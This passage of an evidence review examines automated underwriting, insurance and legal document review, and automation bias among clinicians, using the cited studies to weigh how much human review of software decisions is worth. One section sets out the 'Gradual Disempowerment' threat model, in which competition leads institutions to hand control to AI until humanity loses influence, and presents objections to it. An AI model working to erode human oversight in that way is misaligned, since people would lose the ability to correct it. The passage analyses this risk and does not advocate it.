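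The relief doesn't protect a lender that ignores warning signs. If something in the file contradicts the data, the lender has to investigate. Fannie Mae also offers relief when its software has validated the borrower's income, job or savings, but the lender loses that relief if an investigation would have changed the data.

A lender that refuses a loan the system has approved loses only the profit on it. Lenders seem to use this freedom. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) note in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that lenders often apply tougher standards than the automated systems.

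### How the systems spread

*Automated Underwriting*, a draft paper by Freddie Mac staff (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), reports that lenders had too few underwriters during the refinancing boom of 1992 and 1993, and that the loans they approved took two months to close on average. Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, came out in 1995 and processed 40,000 loans that year.

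Lenders were slow to adopt the systems. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, found complaints in trade journals from the period about fees, equipment and training. One Loan Prospector approval cost around $400 in late 1995, and one lender said it saw no net saving. Neither Freddie Mac, which ran Loan Prospector, nor Fannie Mae, which ran Desktop Underwriter, accepted results from the other's system, so a lender that wanted to compare the two buyers had to pay twice. Most lenders chose the system of the company they already sold to. In the first half of 1997, lenders used the two systems for less than a quarter of eligible loans.

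Then refinancing boomed again, and software was easier to scale up than a staff of underwriters. The systems also let lenders sell loans they couldn't otherwise sell. Loan Prospector could accept borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income if they had other strengths, when manual guidelines usually stopped at 36%. Its rules were secret, so lenders had to use the system to find out whether Freddie Mac would take such a loan.

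By 2001 the two systems handled just over 60% of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, and by 2003 Loan Prospector processed 40,000 applications a day. In 2023, lenders used one of the two for around two thirds of all new American mortgages, including many they didn't sell directly to either company, and by then an "accept" had become a general sign of a sound loan.

Fannie Mae claimed in 2003 that automation had cut the cost of making a loan by as much as $1,500, but it was selling the software. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that early adopters shortened the time from application to closing by only about two days compared with similar lenders. Going back to manual underwriting has become harder. One industry executive said in National Mortgage News that few good manual underwriters remained after the financial crisis, and according to the article, many younger ones had only worked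 with automated systems.

### When Desktop Underwriter changed its answer

The best evidence that a buyer's recommendation affects lending comes from a change Fannie Mae made in July 2017. Until then, Desktop Underwriter had approved only about half of the applicants whose debt payments exceeded 45% of their income, a group that would include the plumber. Fannie Mae had added undisclosed restrictions for them because lenders' data on income and debt had become unreliable before the 2008 crash. Once the data had improved, Fannie Mae removed the restrictions, and the group's approval rate rose to about the same level as everyone else's.

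Like the Kentucky bail law, the update changed the recommendation for people whose circumstances hadn't changed. Rahman used confidential Fannie Mae data to compare counties where lenders relied heavily on Desktop Underwriter with counties where they used it less. Approval rates in the two groups had moved together before the update. Afterwards, the approval rate would have been about 5 percentage points higher in a county where lenders relied entirely on the system than in one where they never used it.

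The increase was larger where non-bank lenders had more of the market, as one would expect if lenders follow the recommendation because it lets them sell the loan. It was smaller where there were more loan officers per applicant, perhaps because those officers had information of their own. But an "approve" is also evidence about the borrower, and a lender with few staff has less information of its own to weigh against it, so the study can't fully separate the effect of being able to sell the loan from the effect of that evidence.

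Following the new recommendations did no visible harm. Over the next two years, borrowers above the 45% line fell behind on payments no more often than those below it, and Rahman found no increase in missed payments even where unemployment rose fastest. The old restrictions had apparently kept out people who could repay.

### A thousand loans judged twice

In 1995 Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 mortgages from one lender as part of an affordable housing programme. Human underwriters had assessed all of them. Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn later ran the loans through a reconstruction of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind. Because Freddie Mac owned every loan, they could see what happened even to borrowers whom either method would have flagged. Gates, Waldron and Zorn reproduce the results, with payment records up to mid-2001. In the last column,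 1 is the average for all the loans.

| Loan Prospector (1995 version) | Human underwriters | Share of loans | Rate of serious delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When Loan Prospector and the human underwriters disagreed, Loan Prospector was right far more often. With the rows combined, the loans that the underwriters accepted went bad at 1.03 times the average rate and those they marked "caution" at 0.96 times, so their ratings did not identify the riskier loans. For Loan Prospector, the figures were 0.21 and 1.63.

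The 2000 version of the system accepted 87% of the same loans, up from 45%. The loans it still flagged were about three times as likely as average to go bad. Because it accepted more loans, the accepted ones went bad more often than before, at 0.70 times the average rate, though still much less often than the flagged ones.

These numbers come from Freddie Mac employees testing a Freddie Mac product. The sample is small and covers one lender's loans in a special programme, where the underwriters may have been working with unfamiliar borrowers. The 2000 version may also have had an unfair advantage, since its designers could learn from loans made in the same years. But none of these problems is likely to explain a gap as large as 0.21 versus 1.75.

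### Two million car loan applications

The strongest study, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), compares machine and human underwriting at one of America's ten largest car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other, with equal odds. The study covers about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers, which led to some 140,000 loans. Because assignment was random, both sides received the same mix of applicants, so any difference in the results comes from how they chose borrowers and set terms.

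The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) less likely to default. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, so this lender was serving risky borrowers.

Part of the difference came from the underwriters' incentive to win deals, which the machine did not have. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans above 125% of the car's value, such as $26,000 borrowed against a $20,000 car. Dealers offer each customer's loan to several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the deal has a reason to keep a risky borrower's loan just below that limit. The human underwriters did lend to riskier people just below the limit, and at lower rates. Three years later, the machine's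 loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than theirs.

According to the abstract of the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the human results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly steady. This is surprising because one might expect experience to help most when a borrower has a short credit history or an unstable income.

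Profit is the lender's measure of success, and some of it came from the machine's higher interest rates, which were 0.44 percentage points above those set by people on average. The experiment compared people alone with a machine alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a person can see the machine's recommendation and override it.

Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta ran a field experiment on AI-based lending models in 2020. According to Jansen and colleagues, it found that human discretion improved on the machine's recommendations. This is compatible with Jansen's own result, because a lender who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve on it with a few well-chosen overrides. Together, the two results are a reason to let lenders override the model and to check how often they are right.

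### Race and the refusal of mortgages

Supporters of automation have long hoped it would reduce discrimination, since the systems don't take race into account. Bhutta and colleagues (2025) used confidential data on mortgage applications that included each system's recommendation.

Minority applicants had lower credit scores on average and borrowed more relative to the property's value, and the systems approved them less often. These differences explained most of the gap in lenders' refusal rates. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained between applicants who looked alike in the data.

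Bias by loan officers could cause that remaining gap, but so could risks that the researchers couldn't see. Bhutta and colleagues used the recommendations of a race-blind automated system to check. If the system also approves minority applicants less often after the researchers account for everything they can observe, it must be responding to facts missing from their data. They found that such facts explained at least part of the gap, and conclude that different treatment by race played a smaller part in recent refusals than earlier research had suggested.

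The study suggests that loan officers, who could have used their discretion to discriminate, mostly did not. It doesn't prove that automation is the cause, because it has no comparison group of lenders without the software. The researchers also told the ABA Banking Journal that lenders may discourage some people from applying, and those people never appear in the data. A race-blind system can still pass on older inequalities, since a low credit score may itself result from past discrimination.

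### Car lenders in the pandemic

Jansen's experiment took place in ordinary times. In *When Models Fail* (2025), Khoei, a doctoral researcher at the University of Kentucky, examines what happened when Covid-19 made past data a poor guide.

Car lenders vary in how much they automate. Capital One and Ford Credit rely almost entirely on software, while Nissan's finance company still underwrites more than half of its loans by hand. Mortgage lenders sell to two dominant buyers with shared systems, but car lenders use their own systems or buy one. This contrast suggests that efficiency alone doesn't lead every lender to automate to the same degree.

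Khoei had no random assignment, so she compared about 180,000 loans on either side of credit scores where automated decisions became more likely, before and after the pandemic began. At Nissan, the chance that software would make the decision jumped by about 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Volkswagen's finance company had similar jumps at 660 and 700. A Nissan borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, but the second is more likely to get an automated decision.

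Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more often, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points within one year and 14.3 within three. They also had longer terms and larger amounts than the human-approved ones. Khoei argues that the underwriters tightened their standards because they knew that government support was inflating credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off, while the models' standards stayed the same. The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders updated the models.

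The estimates are too large to take literally. Only 2.7% of loans in this sample defaulted within three years, so automation can't have added 14 percentage points to a typical borrower's default rate. The method divides the difference in defaults across a line by the difference in automation, which was only about 5 to 9 points in the main estimates. This turns a difference in defaults of roughly one point into an estimate of 14, and magnifies any error in measuring that difference by the same factor. The main results also depend on two lenders.

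Khoei's second comparison gives more believable numbers. Three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that relied entirely on software than at lenders that used both methods, when the average rate was 4.7%. The increase was greatest among borrowers with low credit scores, the group for which Jansen had found the machine's advantage to be largest in normal times. However, lenders that automate everything may differ in other ways that mattered during a pandemic.

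Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for keeping some human underwriters on staff to prepare for a shock, because they are hard to hire once it has begun. Lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people after the pandemic began, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained staff. The human underwriters she studied also worked under unusual conditions, because they couldn't fully see why the software had referred a case and had to form their own view.

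### Many lenders with one set of rules

A mistake in Desktop Underwriter affects lenders across the country on the same day, not just the loans of one human underwriter. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied how this affected house prices in the 1990s.

The study compared early users of Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter. Loan Prospector came with new statistical rules that let people borrow more relative to their income, while Desktop Underwriter at first only automated Fannie Mae's existing rules. Both groups had automated, so a difference between them should come from the rules. Lenders had mostly chosen a system based on which company they already sold loans to, which makes it less likely that bolder lenders had picked the system with looser rules.

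After adopting Loan Prospector, lenders increased their share of large loans (those above 2.5 times the borrower's yearly income) by about 17% compared with lenders using Desktop Underwriter in the same postal area. In areas where the early Loan Prospector lenders' market share was 4.4 percentage points higher, house prices had risen by an extra 1.8% by 1996 and 3.9% by 2000.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan then tested whether house prices in pairs of counties moved together. If one lender with 10% of the market in the first county and a different lender with 10% in the second both adopted Loan Prospector, the correlation between the two counties' house prices would rise by about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that they move in perfect step. Few pairs had that much overlap among early adopters, and a more typical difference in overlap raised the correlation by only 0.006. But by 2001, the systems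 handled most of the two companies' loans, and the effect may have grown as their use spread.

Correlated prices matter because lenders and investors spread their money across the country so that a slump in one place won't ruin them. Spreading it protects them less if the same rules loosen credit everywhere at once. No single lender has a reason to worry about this when it follows the system, and the buyer of its loans rewards it for following.

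Researchers disagree about how much the systems contributed to the housing boom of the 2000s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the systems could explain around half of the rise in prices between 1993 and 2005, mostly because early increases led buyers to expect more. The direct effect was nearer 20%. This calculation assumes that what happened in a few areas would also happen nationally, which they call a strong assumption. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that technology loosened the limits on debt in the 1990s, but they find that mortgages grew at the same rate for rich and poor borrowers during the boom itself. They argue that rising prices led to larger mortgages, and that defaults followed because borrowers and lenders expected prices to keep rising. Their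 national data would not easily show the local differences that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan rely on, so the local effects look better supported than the claim about the boom.

### Life insurance without the blood test

Reinsurers play a similar role in life insurance. A reinsurer takes a share of an insurer's premiums and pays a share of the death claims, although it usually doesn't see the applicants.

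For decades, people who wanted a large life insurance policy gave blood and urine samples and often waited weeks for a decision. Accelerated underwriting skips the samples for applicants who seem healthy based on evidence such as their application answers, prescription histories and driving records. A set of rules or a statistical model either clears each applicant for a quick offer or sends them through the full process.

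Under an automatic reinsurance treaty, the insurer can issue any policy that meets the agreed criteria, and the reinsurer has to take its share. For a case outside those criteria, the insurer normally has to ask the reinsurer about it individually or keep the whole risk. Reinsurers that support accelerated programmes commonly limit the applicant's age and the size of the policy, and they expect to be told about changes to the model. An underwriter who waives the blood test for someone the model has referred may therefore leave the insurer without reinsurance for that policy, even if she is right about the applicant's health. If she orders a test that the model would have skipped, the insurer pays for it and may lose a customer who doesn't want to wait. Treaties are private, so outsiders can't tell how strictly reinsurers enforce these terms.

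Reinsurers also want proof that the model works, and a random holdout is a good way for life insurers to provide it. The insurer tests a random sample of the applicants whom the model has cleared to skip testing. Suppose the model clears 10,000 people and the insurer tests 500 of them. If ten turn out to be smokers who said they weren't, the best estimate is that 2% of all cleared applicants are hidden smokers, with a plausible range of about 1% to 3.6%. If smokers die at two and a half times the rate of similar non-smokers, 2% of them would add about 3% to expected death claims. The insurer can compare that cost with what it saves on tests.

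Applicants who know they might have to give a sample may also answer more honestly. But healthy people in the holdout have to wait, which the programme was meant to avoid.

Insurers can instead check after the sale by requesting medical records for a random sample of new policyholders. This doesn't delay applicants, but the results come too late to set the right price. In the United States, an insurer generally has two years to cancel a policy over a false answer on the application. If the applicant told the truth and the model's estimate of her risk was wrong, the insurer has to keep covering her at the price it offered.

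The full process identifies healthy people whom the model wrongly referred for tests, and the holdout identifies some of the unhealthy people the model wrongly cleared. A mortgage lender cannot check its rejections this way unless it lends to some of the rejected applicants at random.

Most of these checks compare the model with the old process, but experienced underwriters disagree widely about identical cases, as Kahneman's noise audit found. When a model and an underwriter put the same applicant in different price classes, either could be wrong. Death claims would show which was more accurate, but so few healthy 40-year-olds die in the first years of a policy that an insurer may replace the model several times before it has enough claims to judge.

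## Cost pressure from employers and clients

A life insurer is willing to pay for blood tests on some of the applicants its model has cleared because it must pay the death claims if the model is wrong. An employer that pays people to check a system's recommendations also weighs the cost of checking against the losses from mistakes, but much of those losses may fall on others.

### When a human check pays for itself

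A check saves an institution money if:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss the institution bears per error > cost of the review

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each case, so each review costs $2. The system is wrong in 3% of cases, she catches 10% of its errors, and an error that gets through costs her employer $500. Her reviews prevent an average loss of $1.50 a case (0.03 × 0.10 × $500), so the employer saves 50 cents a case by dropping them.

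If the full harm from an error, including the customer's share, is $5,000, the same review is worth $15. The employer still has a reason to cut it because it doesn't pay the other $4,500. It would keep the review if courts or regulators made it pay at least $667 per error.

The formula leaves out the correct recommendations that a reviewer reverses. If she reverses 1% of them, at a cost of $100 each, her work is worth 97 cents less. The work of a reviewer who overrides as badly as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang could have negative value.

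How many errors she catches also depends on how much time she has. The catch rates in this table are invented, but they allow a minute or two just for opening the file and finding the relevant notes.

| Time per case | Cost | Errors caught | Value to the employer | Value counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $10.00 | 60% | $9.00 | $90 |
| 5 minutes | $5.00 | 50% | $7.50 | $75 |
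| 2 minutes | $2.00 | 10% | $1.50 | $15 |
| 30 seconds | $0.50 | 2% | $0.30 | $3 |

The employer does best with five-minute reviews, which gain it $2.50 a case. If the caseload grows two and a half times and the employer hires nobody, the reviewer has only two minutes per case. A manager who measures her work then will find that it costs more than it saves, and may conclude that people are bad at checking software. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, would be far below the bottom row of the table.

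More accurate software also weakens the case for review. If the error rate falls to 1%, the five-minute review is worth only $2.50 to the employer, half of what it costs, although it is worth $25 when all the harm is included.

How much of the loss an employer bears depends largely on whether anyone can trace the harm to the employer. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. When there is a crash, the cause can be identified and someone has to pay, so the market can reward safety. Harm from social media is much harder to trace to a company. The harm from a wrongly refused loan or a nursing-home stay that ended too early is probably closer to the social media case.

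### A software company doubles its output

The most detailed evidence on how rising output affects checking comes from programming. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reads it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate in June 2025, which required engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

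The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Little changed when the officer announced the mandate, and output grew mainly as individual developers used the tools more. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, so some of the doubling may have other causes. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got longer.

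The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review went from 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives roughly:

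| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as much code as before the surge, but the amount that went through without human review grew to about nine times its earlier level. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth still took longer than before the surge. As He and colleagues put it, the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

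None of this visibly damaged the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have found few problems. But these measures don't cover security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and the mandate measured merged pull requests, a count that could not show the loss of review. The evidence also comes from one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

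Evidence from public code is mixed on whether AI-assisted work gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 AI organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people caused it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests that combined human and AI work closed without explicit review. Among these, pull requests from developers with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

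A hospital has more to lose from copying this company, because it may not get the chance to correct a decision to discharge a patient too early, while programmers can usually undo a bad change the next day.

### What clients ask law, audit and consulting firms for

Clients can push a firm to automate, as loan buyers do with lenders, but at the moment they mostly push on price. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have asked their outside lawyers why bills aren't falling if AI makes the work faster, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports similar pressure on consultants from companies such as Bayer and Bristol Myers Squibb. KPMG, itself an audit firm, reportedly told its auditor, Grant Thornton, that AI should have made the audit cheaper, and threatened to leave.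 OnlyCFO's *AI is Coming for Audit Fees*, a newsletter relaying press reports, says the fee fell by 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

A few companies now require their outside law firms to use AI for repetitive or lower-risk work and bill less as a result, according to JD Journal (2025). Most clients don't seem to go that far. In a survey quoted in Everlaw's *Industry Observers Predict GenAI Will Disrupt Client-Firm Relationships and Billing Models*, 80% of in-house lawyers neither required nor encouraged outside firms to use generative AI. Warren (2026), in *The great AI disconnect*, reports on a Thomson Reuters survey in which more than half of corporate lawyers thought their outside firms should use AI, but 68% didn't know whether they did and so could hardly penalise a firm for doing the work by hand.

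Other clients want less automation. In a September 2025 poll of more than 400 American in-house lawyers by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, some wanted their outside lawyers not to use AI at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*. Mint's *Smart bots, big bills* reports that clients in India who are worried about invented data have asked consulting firms for more hands-on work from senior staff. The firms cite the cost of those staff as a reason not to cut fees.

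Law firms have so far mostly resisted client pressure to cut fees. Realtid's *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt*, a Swedish article from October 2026, describes a survey of about 130 in-house lawyers by Juro, which sells contract software. Of these, 79% thought clients should pay less when AI speeds up the work, and 84% had seen no noticeable reduction. Juro would benefit if companies moved work in-house, so its survey may overstate in-house lawyers' discontent. But American law firms raised their hourly rates by an average of 7.3% in 2025, which suggests that clients don't yet have more bargaining power than firms.

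How clients pay may affect human review more than what they say about AI. Suppose an associate costs her firm $100 an hour and the firm bills $400 for her time. An extra hour spent checking an AI-drafted contract earns the firm $300 under hourly billing and costs it $100 under a fixed fee. Deloitte's *AI set to reshape legal work, law firm pricing and legal careers* describes a survey of 121 legal leaders, who expected hourly work to fall from 72% to 44% within two or three years. A client who negotiates a fixed fee to stop a firm padding its hours may also give it a reason to check less. The firm won't cut every check, because it still has to consider its reputation and malpractice risk, but it won't be paid extra for the checks it keeps.

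### Document review in lawsuits

Lawyers have been arguing over automated document review for well over a decade. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests, which can mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers traditionally searched for keywords and read the results. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searches in a case with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones but had found about 20%.

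In technology-assisted review, also known as predictive coding, a lawyer who knows the case marks a small set of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which features distinguish the two groups and scores the remaining documents. The lawyer then corrects batches of scores, and the software learns from each batch, until the results stop changing much. A later method, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The software keeps sending reviewers the unread documents it scores highest and learns from every answer, and the reviewers stop when they find hardly any new relevant documents.

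The main measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Nobody knows the total, so lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of what the software rejected. Suppose a search of 1,000,000 documents finds 80,000 relevant ones and rejects 880,000 documents unread. If a lawyer reads 2,000 of the rejects and finds 30 relevant ones, or 1.5%, the search probably missed about 13,200. Then:

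recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 13,200) ≈ 86%

With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be from 81% to 90%. The estimate also depends on the lawyer who reads the sample, because recall looks higher than it is if she overlooks relevant documents in it.

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted and manual document review in 2011, using results from a US government research programme. Teams with software found 77% of the relevant documents on average, while manual reviewers found 59%. A far larger share of the documents the software teams selected was relevant, and people had to read only about 2% of all the documents, which greatly reduced the work. However, Cormack had worked on one of the systems, and the comparison covered only five topics.

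Lawyers still hesitated to use computer-assisted review, and Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in 2011 that many of them seemed to be waiting for a court to approve it. He did so in a discrimination case with about three million documents, calling it an acceptable way to search in appropriate cases (Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*). He had earlier rejected the defendant's plan to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated $5 each, because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents scored lower. Orrick's *Federal Court Approves for First Time Computer-Assisted Document Review* (2012) notes that the opinion described keyword and manual searches as sometimes "quite costly" and "not very effective". A district judge upheld the ruling in April 2012, so lawyers who used the software had a precedent to cite if something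 went wrong.

By 2015 Peck considered it settled law that courts would let a party use the software if that party wanted to. A year later, a New York City employee who was suing the city for discrimination asked him to make the city use it. Peck refused, although he thought the software was cheaper and better than keywords and would have liked the city to choose it (Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*). He wrote that the party producing the documents is usually best placed to choose the method, and that its search has to be reasonable and proportionate but doesn't have to use the best tool. He added that declining to use the software might become unreasonable once it was widely enough used. Chris Dale, a commentator on electronic evidence, thought an English court would have ordered the city to use it.

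The city had an economic reason to refuse the software. Some vendors charged more for it than for keyword searches, and a party normally recovers the extra cost by paying for fewer hours of reading. But the city's salaried lawyers were going to read the documents, so reading for fewer hours might not have saved it money.

The side that searches for documents pays for the search, but a missed document mostly hurts its opponent. Missing an embarrassing email may even help the searching side, in which case its loss in the formula is negative and it gains nothing from a more careful check. Courts partly correct for this by letting the opponent challenge the search and by ordering a party to redo a deficient one. A party has much more reason to check for confidential letters to its own lawyers, because handing one over by mistake hurts it directly.

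### Will competition eliminate the reviewers?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI improves, companies that keep strict human oversight will probably lose to those that hand control to machines. A firm can copy software cheaply, while an expert takes years to train. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the change harder to reverse. The paper argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that humanity could permanently lose its influence once that dependence ends.

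In the example above, a firm that keeps its two-minute review makes 50 cents less per case than a rival that drops it. The firm can survive this if both would otherwise make $3 a case, since it earns only a sixth less, but if both would otherwise make 50 cents, it earns nothing. Customers would gain an average of $13.50 a case from the review, so they should be willing to pay the extra 50 cents, but only if they can tell which firm does the review and believe that it works. The argument is therefore strongest where profits are thin and mistakes are hard to see.

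Manual underwriters became scarce after mortgage lenders automated, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but some car lenders kept their human underwriters and had a smaller rise in defaults during the pandemic. A firm that keeps people may look inefficient for years and then, if it survives that long, do better in a crisis.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, questions how strong the competition would be. It argues that governments can regulate companies, and that the few leading AI companies and countries could coordinate to avoid a result none of them wants. It also argues that people would still own the capital, so power is more likely to be concentrated in a few hands than lost by everyone. And if an AI system is reliably aligned with people's goals and decides better than they do, refusing to hand over a decision could be the mistake. The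 coordination argument is less convincing for hospitals, lenders and law firms, since thousands of them can't easily agree to keep their reviewers, though regulation could still bind them all.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that speeds up automation and leave out people who organise against it. Resistance from nurses' unions, families suing UnitedHealth and doctors complaining about Medicare's pilot has cost the institutions money and forced some disclosure, but UnitedHealth hasn't had to give up its algorithm and the Medicare pilot is still running.

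Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of catastrophic predictions about AI, but they also expect that a person who has to approve every output will often either stop checking properly or lose out to a less safe competitor. They argue that approving each output is only one form of oversight, and an extreme one. For example, instead of having someone spend two minutes on each of 100 cases, an employer could use the same total time for 40-minute reviews of five cases chosen at random. The reviewer would miss most of the individual errors but would have time to discover an error that the system keeps repeating.

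## What the human reviewer still does, and how responsibility wears away

Spending forty minutes on a file helps only if the file contains facts that the system missed or misread, the reviewer recognises the mistake, and her employer lets her correct it without penalising her.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer can change a bad decision if she has enough time, some information that doesn't come from the system, the competence to judge it, the authority to override the recommendation, and reasonable safety in using that authority. If she lacks any one of these, she can still sign off on the decision even though she may be unable to change it.

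| Missing condition | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She signs before she could have read the file | Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim |
| Independent information | She checks the system's answer against the system's own account of the case | A medical director who reads only an AI-written summary |
| Competence | She reads everything and doesn't notice the mistake | A doctor who has stopped making diagnoses herself |
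| Authority | She notices the mistake but can't change the result | A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to override an alert |
| Safety | She could change the result but fears for her job | A naviHealth coordinator held to the 1% target, if the reports are right |

An auditor would find the same signature in all five files.

Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 80% of the system's mistakes, independently of the others. The reviewer then corrects 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the mistakes. If her employer cuts her time so much that she properly reads only 20% of the files, she corrects about 8%. Training that made her judgement perfect would raise this to only about 10%, so a course on the limits of AI can't make up for having too little time to read the files. In practice the conditions affect each other, since an expert needs less time than a beginner, but expertise doesn't help with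 files she never opens.

A reviewer who faces a penalty for deviating from the system's advice may have sensible personal reasons to follow it. Experiments on automation bias mostly remove that penalty, because no patient, lawsuit or job depends on the answers. They show how often people follow wrong advice when they face no penalty for rejecting it.

### Mammograms with the wrong answer attached

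In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers simulated an AI system that suggested a category for each image, and the radiologists believed it was real. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

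| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that this surprised him. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

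These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A hospital's real error rate should also differ from the one in the experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. Users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, but they get very little practice at catching errors from one that is wrong in 1%. The experiment can't show which effect would matter more.

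Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias (Medical Xpress, 2023). Skitka's flight simulator study with students supports this. A radiologist who feels accountable mainly to someone who counts overrides might show more automation bias instead.

### Doctors with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

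Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. These doctors had just learned that chatbots make mistakes, and using this one was optional. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

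*Mitigating Automation Bias*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested a remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI. They assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate the chatbot had been on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Cues about which advice to check seem to help, but the ratings came from three other language models. If those models tend to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, the light will tend to be green even when the advice is wrong.

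Many systems cite sources so that users can check the systems' answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers with sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Overall, 37 doctors improved and only one got worse. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice, but this is still good evidence that doctors can use such advice well.

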